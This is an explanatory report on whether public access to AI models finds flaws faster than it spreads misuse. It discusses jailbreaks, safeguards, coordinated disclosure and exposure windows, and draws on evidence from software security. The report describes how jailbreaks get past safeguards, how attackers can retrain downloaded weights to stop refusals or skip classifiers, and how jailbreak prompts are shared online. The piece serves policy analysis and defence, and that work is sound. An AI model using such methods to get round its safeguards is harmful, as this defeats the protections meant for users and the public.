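# Does broad public access find flaws in AI models faster than it spreads misuse?

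## What would it mean for public access to make AI models safer?

Public access to an AI model means that people outside the organisation that built it can use it, probe it and, in some cases, download it and run it themselves. People have long disputed whether such access makes models safer. Programmers who publish their source code have argued for decades that the more people can examine a system, the sooner someone finds and fixes its flaws. According to this "many-eyes" argument, wide access lets people fix flaws before attackers can profit from them. Opponents answer that attackers get the same access, and that a flaw in an AI model may be much easier to exploit than to fix.

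Public access to AI models has both safety benefits and risks. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, argued that the more a developer opens up a system, the easier outside audits and community research become, and the harder risks are to control. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that publishing a model lets more people test it, which makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, though "not guaranteed", but also makes the model's protections easier to remove. Schneier (2000), in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, wrote of an earlier version of this debate, about software, that the two sides shared a goal and differed only over how to reach it. The remaining disagreement is about facts, namely who learns of a flaw, when they learn of it, and how soon it is repaired.

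### Models, weights and safeguards

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's request to produce an answer. Developers train a model by running a program that adjusts the weights, over enormous quantities of text, until the model gives good answers. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and a large enough computer can run the model.

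A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a licensed provider controls. Users send requests and receive answers without access to the weights, and the developer can change the model's protections for all of them at once. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call these models "open source", though most of their developers withhold the training code and data. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

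A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers usually combine several. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who may have an account, and review records of past use for patterns of abuse. Many also run a safety classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this as a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it is part of any downloaded copy, but the classifier is a separate system that someone running their own copy can leave off.

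Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let dangerous ones through. Anthropic sets its own to block some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. This leads to false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless.

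A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one technique. Weaker ones only unlock requests that the developer had blocked out of caution, as a safety margin. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and adds that flaws in ordinary software are generally easier to find and patch.

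"Flaw" is a broader term than "jailbreak". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without anyone intending harm and before any harm has happened, so an unused jailbreak counts as one. The paper reserves "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, such as a fraud committed with the help of a jailbreak.

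### Who can examine a model

Access comes in degrees. At its narrowest, only the developer's staff can use the model, as when Google first announced its image generator Imagen. Staff can see everything, including the weights, training data and logs, but there are few of them. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find all the critical flaws in their systems, especially those that arise in uses they did not foresee.

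The next group is invited testers, outside experts whom the developer admits for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its flaws. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic brought in outside red-teaming organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, and ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. A developer can also expand the group of testers in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases.

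Paying users form a much larger group. Many of them reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests, and some developers allow customers to train the model further on their own examples. The developer can still see who is asking what, limit the rate of requests and close accounts. This oversight can also hinder researchers, because testing a safeguard looks much like trying to defeat it. Some researchers therefore ask for a safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not sue or ban people who test a system in good faith.

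The number and variety of users rise steeply when anyone can open a chat window, often without paying. But each user can still only type something in and look at the output, and Solaiman notes that this kind of access limits outside research.

Anyone who downloads the weights can do far more. Researchers can look inside the model and repeat their experiments on a version that will not change. Attackers can retrain it, with nobody watching, until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they may also use it to look for weaknesses in similar closed models. Releasing the weights is irreversible, because removing them from a website deters casual abusers but does not delete the copies that people have already made.

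A model can move from one level to another before its developer intends, and it can also sit at two levels at once. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The public can therefore use the model but not all of its capabilities, so any claim about "public access" has to specify what the public can access.

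### From discovery to repair

Finding a flaw protects people only if the finder reports it, the developer accepts the report as genuine and worth acting on, someone builds a fix, and the fix reaches every copy of the model in use.

Each step can fail. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer before the public, so that the developer can fix the flaw before the details come out. The finder has to know whom to tell, and Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers often do not; many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. A developer may turn a report away because its programme does not cover that kind of flaw. A flaw may also affect several companies' models, and a report to one company does little for the others unless somebody passes it on. The last step depends almost entirely on how the developer released the model. Updating the servers fixes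 a hosted model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Attackers also go through stages, first learning of the flaw, then adapting it to their purpose and using it. They may learn of it by reading about it or by rediscovery, which means independently finding a flaw that someone else already knows. Adapting it can be quick or laborious. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic scores the first two steps separately, as "discoverability" (how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique) and "ease of weaponization" (how much skill and effort it takes to turn that knowledge into a working attack).

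*On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives a formal account of the order in which six events can occur. Three belong to the defenders: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, and users have the fix in place. The other three are that the public learns of the flaw, someone publishes a working exploit, and attacks occur. There are 70 possible orders. In the best, all three of the defenders' events come first. In the worst, attacks come first and the fix reaches users last. CERT/CC also assumes that adversaries know whatever the public knows, so a public post about an unrepaired flaw lets attackers start working on it, whatever the post's author intended.

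To compare open and closed access, we need to measure how long before or after the first attack a fix arrives, not just which comes first. If we record only the order, a fix that arrives an hour before the attack counts the same as one that arrives a year before, and a fix that is a day late counts the same as one that is a decade late.

### The exposure window

Schneier called the period of danger a "window of exposure". A simple version of it, the exposure window, is the time during which attackers know a flaw and it is not yet fixed:

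W = max(0, T_fix − T_attack)

T_fix is the day the repair reaches users, and T_attack is the day attackers learn of the flaw, both counted in days from the model's release. If the repair comes first, T_fix − T_attack is negative and W is zero. Four cases with invented numbers show how the formula behaves.

| Case | Access and discovery | T_attack | T_fix | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Closed. Defenders find the flaw on day 200 and repair it in 30 days. | 300 | 230 | 0 |
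| (b) | Closed. Defenders find it only on day 400 and repair it in 30 days. | 300 | 430 | 130 days |
| (c) | Public, hosted. Everyone learns on day 20 and repair takes 10 days. | 20 | 30 | 10 days |
| (d) | Public, downloaded. Everyone learns on day 20, and some copies never receive the repair. | 20 | never | no end |

Opening access lengthens the window from zero to ten days for a developer that would otherwise have been in case (a), and shortens it by 120 days for one that would have been in case (b). A developer with a closed model does not know which case it is in, because it cannot see what attackers have found. On these invented numbers, opening access gives a shorter window on average if the chance of being in case (b) is above 1 in 13, about 8%. Other numbers would change the threshold, but the comparison would have the same form.

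Let r be the time a repair takes, and let L be the defenders' lead, the number of days by which they learn of the flaw before attackers do. The length of the window is then W = max(0, r − L), so the defenders are safe if their lead is at least as long as the repair takes. In case (a) the lead is 100 days and the repair takes 30. In case (b) the lead is minus 100 days. In case (c) everyone learns of the flaw together, so L is zero and W equals the repair time, whether they learn on day 20 or day 200. Early discovery is the main attraction of having many people examine a system, but it helps only if the defenders hear before the attackers or if publicity makes the developer work faster. Case (c) assumes that publicity shortens the repair from thirty days to ten. Campaigners for full disclosure of software flaws also relied on publicity to speed up repairs, but Schneier thought this worked only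 some of the time, since plenty of vendors ignored what outsiders published.

In case (d), the outcome depends on repair. With ordinary software, the people who fail to install a patch are mostly potential victims, so they have a reason to install it. But someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has their own copy and every reason to keep the old version. Innocent users of old copies also matter, because developers who build products on a flawed model take on its flaws.

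These quantities are hard to observe. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to compute similar intervals for software, where flaws have been recorded for far longer than in AI. Among 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, they found a dated patch for only 590 (15.7%) and a published date for the report to the vendor for none. T_attack is the harder of the two to observe, because attackers may have known of a flaw long before the first recorded attack.

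Even with perfect dates, W would leave out a lot, including severity. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they give an attacker compared with the tools available at the time. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. One of its examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Debates about open-weight releases center on a similar comparison called marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools.

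W also doesn't count attackers. Schneier drew the window as an area under a curve whose height depends on how many people can exploit the flaw, and he expected that number to rise sharply once somebody published an automatic tool. Counting attackers can reverse the ranking of the cases above. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five attackers know about the flaw in case (b) and a thousand know about it in case (c). The closed model then has 650 attacker-days of exposure and the public one has 10,000, even though the public model's window is thirteen times shorter.

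The formula also treats a repair as happening on one day. CERT/CC notes that a fix spreads through many separate copies of the software, each with its own state. Schneier cited credit-card thefts in early 2000 through a hole in Microsoft's web server, even though a patch had existed for a year and a half. A hosted model avoids this delay, but its repairs can still be partial if a retrained classifier stops most attempts at a jailbreak and lets a few through.

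Finally, a flaw may come back in a new form. Developers often repair a model by training it on examples of known attacks, and attackers then look for others, a contest that Bengio and colleagues call "cat and mouse". If a small change to an old technique gets past the new defence, T_fix for the original flaw is accurate but nearly worthless, because attackers can use the changed technique until the developer blocks that too.

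## Have many eyes made software safer, and does the reasoning carry over to AI?

The many-eyes argument was originally about ordinary bugs and did not consider attackers. The programmer Eric Raymond watched volunteers build the Linux operating system over the internet, then tried their method on his own mail program, fetchmail. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), he summed up the lesson as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He also gave a longer, more careful version, in which a project with enough testers and co-developers will soon have someone pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

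The crowd must be able to fix faults as well as notice them, a requirement the "many eyes" slogan leaves out. Linux users could do both because they had the source code and many of them were programmers. Fixes also went out quickly, because Linux at that time released a new version every few weeks and sometimes within hours. Someone who uses a chatbot through a web page can notice a fault, but only the developer can fix it.

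In security, attackers study the same code as defenders. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) compared the computer experts' slogan that there is "no security through obscurity" with the military one that loose lips sink ships. Swire thought that whether disclosure helps security depends on the setting. An army that published a map of its minefields would learn little from outsiders about laying mines, and would show the enemy where the mines are. Software makers, however, cannot keep flaws in their code hidden for long, and publishing the code prompts programmers to improve it.

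Much depends on how much an attacker learns from each attack, a variable that Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) singles out. Someone who steps on a mine learns one position and may not survive to try again. Someone attacking a program can try thousands of times on a copy at home and soon learns whatever its maker was hiding. A hosted AI model falls between these cases, because attackers can try often but the developer can watch them and close their accounts. Attackers who download a model's weights can test it at home, as they can with the program, without the developer watching or cutting them off.

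### When openness helps both sides equally

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that opening a system makes it neither more nor less secure in the long run if nothing else favours attackers or defenders, because openness helps both sides find flaws faster, and helps them equally.

The proof borrows a model from reliability engineering. Each bug i has its own rate Eᵢ, and the probability that it survives t random tests is e^(−Eᵢt). Testing removes the easily triggered bugs first, so progress slows down. In a large system with many bugs, the chance that the next test causes a failure settles at roughly

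E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code and t is the amount of testing so far. Ten times the testing gives a tenth of the failure rate.

If hiding the source code makes everyone work λ times as hard to find a bug, an attacker's attempt is worth only 1/λ of an attempt with the source code. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems.) That alone would cut the attacker's success rate to K/(λt). But the defenders had the same handicap, so their t hours of testing were worth only t/λ hours with the source code and left the system with λ times the failure rate. The two λs cancel, and the attacker's success rate is K/t again. For example, if 10,000 hours of testing yield open software that fails once in 10,000 hours, the same amount of testing yields the same failure rate for closed software.

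The result assumes that there are enough bugs for the statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people discover them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions. He wanted to direct attention to how real systems differ from these assumptions, since any lasting advantage for open or closed systems has to come from those differences.

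Flaws are rarely fixed immediately. According to one history that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Flaws can also be related, so finding one can lead to others. For about twenty years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Anderson also thought that a vendor's paid evaluators often found far fewer flaws than hostile outsiders did once the product was on sale, which is a reason to give outsiders access.

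A large number of bugs can favour the attacker even when everything else is equal. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, or one in a thousand, and so will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker found.

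Several of these assumptions fit AI models poorly. A universal jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and attackers who know one technique can try variations on it, so jailbreaks are probably less independent than software bugs. In this respect, AI models look more like the cash-machine processors than the ideal case, so publishing a single jailbreak may matter a great deal to both attackers and defenders.

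### Do the flaws run out?

Finding flaws makes a system safer only if it leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. If the supply is practically endless, publishing one more flaw just gives attackers something to read. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this into a calculation. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it along with a patch leads to some break-ins, because many people install patches late. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the flaw anyway. The attacker exploits it secretly for a while, at an extra cost of C_priv, until it comes out and the public phase follows as before. Publishing is better only if

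p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation would do a quarter of the damage that follows publication, for example, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla estimated p from a US government index of software flaws, which gave him 1,391 usable cases in widely used programs. He looked separately at four products, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant downward trend in the number of new flaws per quarter in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Half the flaws would be found in roughly two and a half to three and a half years on the reading most favourable to flaw hunting, but the data were also compatible with no depletion at all.

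Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, delay has value because people would rather suffer a loss later than now. With a 3% annual discount rate, publication is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker causes losses at least 12% greater than discovery by a researcher. He doubted that the difference was that large, because large-scale secret exploitation tends to be noticed. But he called his data set poor and accepted that the evidence could not show that looking for flaws was a bad idea.

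Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter thought the data set might explain the result, so for *Milk or Wine* they built a better one by hand for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and searched old versions of the source code for the release in which each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws were becoming rarer, but the decline was slow, with a median flaw lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

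These studies suggest that determined people can deplete the flaws in a stable body of code. They do not show that publishing the code is enough, because OpenBSD's own developers were running an organised search for flaws. A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking, and Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that flaw reports do not record how many people searched, for how long, or with how much skill. OpenBSD also changed slowly, with at least 61% of the code in the last version they studied unchanged from the first. AI developers often replace a model within months, which may introduce new flaws.

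Rescorla's inequality depends on how flaws are repaired as well as how they are found. He pointed out that automatic patching would lower C_pub, and that a maker who could fix a flaw without revealing it would change the calculation. The developer of a hosted AI model can do both. If it can repair the model for everyone before the details come out, C_pub is close to zero and reporting the flaw is worthwhile even if p is small. With downloaded copies that nobody can update, C_pub could be large and stay large for years.

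### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have since measured the probability p. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined a private stock of more than 200 exploits for flaws that were at first unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for finding software flaws, still quotes that figure. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and found that 15% to 20% of them had been discovered independently at least twice within a year.

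The gap probably comes largely from what each team counted. A private stock contains flaws that other people had so far missed, while public records are full of flaws that many people are looking for. The difference also grows with time. At a constant 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about a quarter of a stock of flaws within five years, compared with two thirds at 20% a year.

How often people independently rediscover the same flaw complicates the arguments for both openness and secrecy. If rediscovery is rare, publishing a flaw probably tells attackers about something they didn't know, which is a reason to wait until it is fixed. If rediscovery is common, keeping a flaw secret protects people only briefly. In either case, it makes sense to tell the developer privately and press for a quick fix. No single rediscovery rate applies to all flaws in AI models, because a technique that takes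 a specialist weeks to develop is much harder to rediscover than one that any curious user could stumble on.

### Publicity, numbers and the speed of repair

Some evidence supports the campaigners who rely on publicity to speed up repairs. Anderson saw companies ship a fix only after television coverage. He also gave one vendor a grace period before publication, and its departments spent all of it arguing about which of them was to blame. In 2004 Arora, Telang and Xu argued from theory that either disclosure should come sooner or vendors should bear more liability. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured the effect of disclosure in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. Open-source vendors also released patches faster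 than closed-source ones.

That supports the case for publicity, but attackers read the same announcements and can exploit a flaw before the patch arrives, even if the patch takes half as long.

There is less support for the idea that bigger crowds repair flaws faster. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) examined about 9,800 software projects and 22,700 flaws in the public CVE catalogue. The median repair took 34 days overall, 68 days in projects with more than a thousand contributors, and 24 to 28 days in smaller ones. Projects with 5 to 50 core developers were the fastest, at 20 days. These correlations are weak, and the largest projects include operating systems that bundle other people's software, so size itself may not slow repairs. Steady work seems to help, since the more active projects took 25 days and the less active ones 64.

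The best-known case against the many-eyes argument is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. The flaw let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's source code was public, but the flaw stayed in released versions for about two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found it in the spring of 2014. Millions of people depended on the code, but the project had only about one full-time developer. Anderson had written that the assurance of a component depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and that volunteers mostly want to fix the failures that irritate them.

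After Heartbleed, companies paid for more developers and auditors to work on OpenSSL. By the end of 2016, monthly code changes had tripled, the code had become simpler, and the project had found and fixed 91 more flaws. Anyone judging OpenSSL by its count of known flaws would have thought it was getting worse. The licence had always allowed this scrutiny, but now companies were paying for it. The episode therefore supports a modest version of the many-eyes argument, in which outside scrutiny requires access but access alone does not produce it.

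### Many more finders, the same pace of repair

By 2026, software had gained many of the reviewers it had lacked, and many of them were AI systems. Lbath and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI systems that search for software flaws without human help, and compared it with more than 300,000 CVE records. The systems had become accurate. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then open only to selected partners. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports one group obtained with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true.

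The number of published flaws grew at the same time, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The number of distinct people and organisations credited with finding them rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and newcomers received 70% of the credits. Among flaws of known age, severe ones at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as the year before. This matters for the question of depletion because code that people had examined for years still held many serious flaws, which a new kind of search could reach. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, so nobody knows how much of the growth is due to AI.

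Repair did not speed up to match. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' reports to vendors. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Whether anyone fixed a flaw at all depended heavily on how the report arrived:

| How the report reached the code's owner | Reported | Fixed | Share |
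|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own routine (2021) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, a team of Google researchers (2019–2021) | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent (to October 2026) | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| syzbot, automated reports about the Linux kernel (2019–2023) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic's findings, after an outside firm's review (to November 2026) | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
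| Anthropic's findings, sent directly (to November 2026) | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures include only repairs made within 90 days, Anthropic's reports are recent, and the programmes differ in the severity of their findings. But syzbot's low figure predates AI discovery, which suggests that maintainers already struggled with bulk reports. Vendors that looked for flaws in their own code did better, and three of them shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. AI-assisted discovery seems to help most when the people who find and fix flaws work for the same organisation, which fits poorly with the many-eyes argument's reliance on outsiders.

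Attackers have not obviously gained either. Among flaws that the US government lists as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay before listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues could not tell whether defenders were coping with more flaws, and more severe ones, or whether attackers had yet to use the new tools at scale.

A finished fix may also take a long time to reach users. Android phones run a modified version of the Linux kernel, and once programmers post a fix for Linux, anyone can see which code was faulty. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tracked fixes for a set of serious kernel flaws. The fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach the shared versions of the kernel that Google maintains for Android, counting only those that had arrived. They took a median of 181 days to reach Google's own Pixel phones. The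 second figure is based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone, but a delay that long would leave users exposed for about six months after attackers could have learned of the problem.

Coordinated disclosure relies on nobody else finding a flaw while the vendor is fixing it. In October 2026 that assumption failed for PHP, a programming language used for many websites. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of silence ended.

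Three reports in six weeks is a much faster rate of rediscovery than RAND's 5.7% a year would suggest, but one case cannot establish a new rate. Even so, the trend has led the Linux maintainers to ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as if it were already public.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

People had begun applying these lessons to AI well before any of this happened. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Critics at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and published the code so that others could study the threat. They gave the larger models' weights to researchers on request and released them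 to everyone some months later. Also drawing on software security, they argued that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders needed to understand the attack, and that obscurity is not an effective defense.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and should be made accessible for that reason, as in information security. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 to show how easily an attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay of about a month that is common for software flaws.

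In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that both camps were relying on assumptions that hold for software but might not hold for AI. They proposed asking, for any piece of research, how much publishing it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

Whether the reasoning carries over to AI depends first on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, learning it from each other or reading it in somebody else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the last possibility, because if everyone reasons that a rival will publish soon, everyone publishes. Researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. New software flaws keep appearing and are fairly easy to find, so attackers may well find them unaided.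 A scientific advance in AI is harder to make. A government's propaganda unit might manage it, but most wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power. Defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, so they are the most likely to have made the discovery already. Attackers may therefore learn more from publication than defenders do.

Attackers must also be able to use what is published. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others require a lot of money and further knowledge. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps highly capable groups that nearly discovered it themselves, while code helps less capable groups. Trained weights help people who could not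 afford the training, which includes a large part of the public.

Publication can help defenders by bringing more people to work on a solution or by alerting those who did not know about the problem. It helps more when the problem is harder to notice. A software flaw is one of many possible weak points, so a report of it is valuable. Some misuse of AI is obvious from the start. For example, people can recognize that text generators can write fake news without seeing a working fake-news generator. Later evidence from software gives a further reason for caution, since the number of finders multiplied in 2026 but repair times did not change.

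The next question is whether a solution exists. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a patch fully resolves the flaw, though Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. In other fields, a solution may be costly or may not exist. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

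Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble these cases more than it resembles software, because so much of it exploits social habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Detectors for AI-generated material offer some defence, but attackers can use a detector to select material that gets past it. When Grover's creators filtered its articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such examples.

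Finally, a solution has to spread. A website's owner can change it for every visitor at once, but locks have to be replaced building by building, and each person has to learn to distrust voices on the telephone. Considering all these factors, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

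Their argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and it concerns research that helps people misuse AI against the rest of society. A flaw in a model's safeguards is different because the safeguard has an owner who can change it. By their test of how solutions spread, a hosted model resembles a website and a downloaded model resembles a building full of locks. Finding a jailbreak also often takes far less skill than scientific research, so attackers are more likely to know of it already. Under their framework, publicizing a hosted model's flaws is therefore easier to justify than releasing weights, provided that developers can repair jailbreaks at all. Software itself now fits the case for disclosure less well, because most bulk reports go unfixed and a public fix can take half a year to reach a phone.

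### The economic case for open weights

Recent work in economics gives defenders of openness a different starting point. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes it cheap to produce work, the human capacity to check that work becomes the scarce resource. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls far more slowly because verification takes human time and experience. Companies gain from deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, while everyone else bears much of the risk. The paper warns that using one AI system to check another can create false confidence, because the two may share blind spots.

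They frame open source as a choice between distributed verification and tail risk, the risk of rare but extreme harm. On this reasoning, open weights mainly make independent security research easier. A university laboratory can study a model it could never afford to train, without asking the developer's permission, and can publish results the developer would rather not see. If safety is limited by a lack of checking, the benefit of easier checking could outweigh the extra help to attackers, many of whom already have other tools.

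Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone is the obvious difficulty for the economic argument, because the same download that saves a university the cost of training saves an attacker that cost too. The argument therefore works only if researchers make better use of the saving than attackers do. That is plausible where there are many outside researchers and the developer acts on what they find, but doubtful where a single successful misuse would be catastrophic and later checking could not make up for it.

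Experience with software also casts doubt on the idea that human checking is the bottleneck. AI agents now confirm flaws about as reliably as experts do, and the backlog is now with the maintainers who must accept, test and ship repairs. Open weights could shorten that backlog if outsiders used them to develop better safeguards, but would lengthen it if outsiders used them only to find more flaws. Still, independent researchers can look for flaws that a developer has a commercial reason to overlook, which the developer's own agents cannot do.

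### Where the two sides predict different things

Much of this disagreement is about quantities that someone could measure, such as how much of the published material attackers already know. If they know most of it, independent testers of the same model should keep reporting the same flaws, and methods that researchers have reported privately should already be in circulation. If reports rarely overlap, keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is more useful. The rate of overlap should be measured separately for simple and laborious jailbreaks, because an average would hide the rate for the more dangerous kind.

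Researchers can also measure whether flaws are running out, provided they record the effort spent finding them, which the early software studies could not do. Without that record, a fall in reports is weak evidence. Contests and paid testing programmes can count the hours that people of known skill need to find a new flaw in the same model. Defenders of openness should expect those hours to rise as repairs accumulate, whereas in Anderson's million-bug system they would barely change. The developer's next model offers another test, because the hours should stay high if the lessons carry over and drop back if they don't.

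The many-eyes argument also predicts that more outside finders will lead to more repairs. In software in 2026, this was true of curated reports but mostly false of bulk ones. For AI models, the figures to compare are the share of outside reports that lead to a change, how long the change takes, and how long it holds before a variant gets past it. For open weights, the number of people who move to the repaired version also matters, as does whether outside researchers produce safeguards that other developers adopt.

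Finally, the two sides expect different people to appear in recorded cases of misuse. If open access adds little to what attackers could already do, most serious cases should involve people who already had the skill or the tools. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a growing number should involve moderately skilled people who can use a published jailbreak or a set of weights but could not have produced either.

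## What do public jailbreak communities find, and who uses it?

People have been sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT since the day OpenAI released it, 30 November 2022. A shared jailbreak is usually a prompt that a user pastes into the chat along with a question the model would otherwise refuse, so using someone else's takes no skill. The groups that swap these prompts closely resemble the crowd in the many-eyes argument, since anyone can join without the developer's permission, but unlike Raymond's Linux volunteers, they cannot repair the flaws they find.

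People share jailbreak prompts mostly on Reddit forums, in Discord chat groups joined by invitation, and on websites that collect prompts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Do Anything Now* that one Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. Visitors to the website JailbreakChat voted on which prompts worked best.

### Who posts jailbreaks, and why

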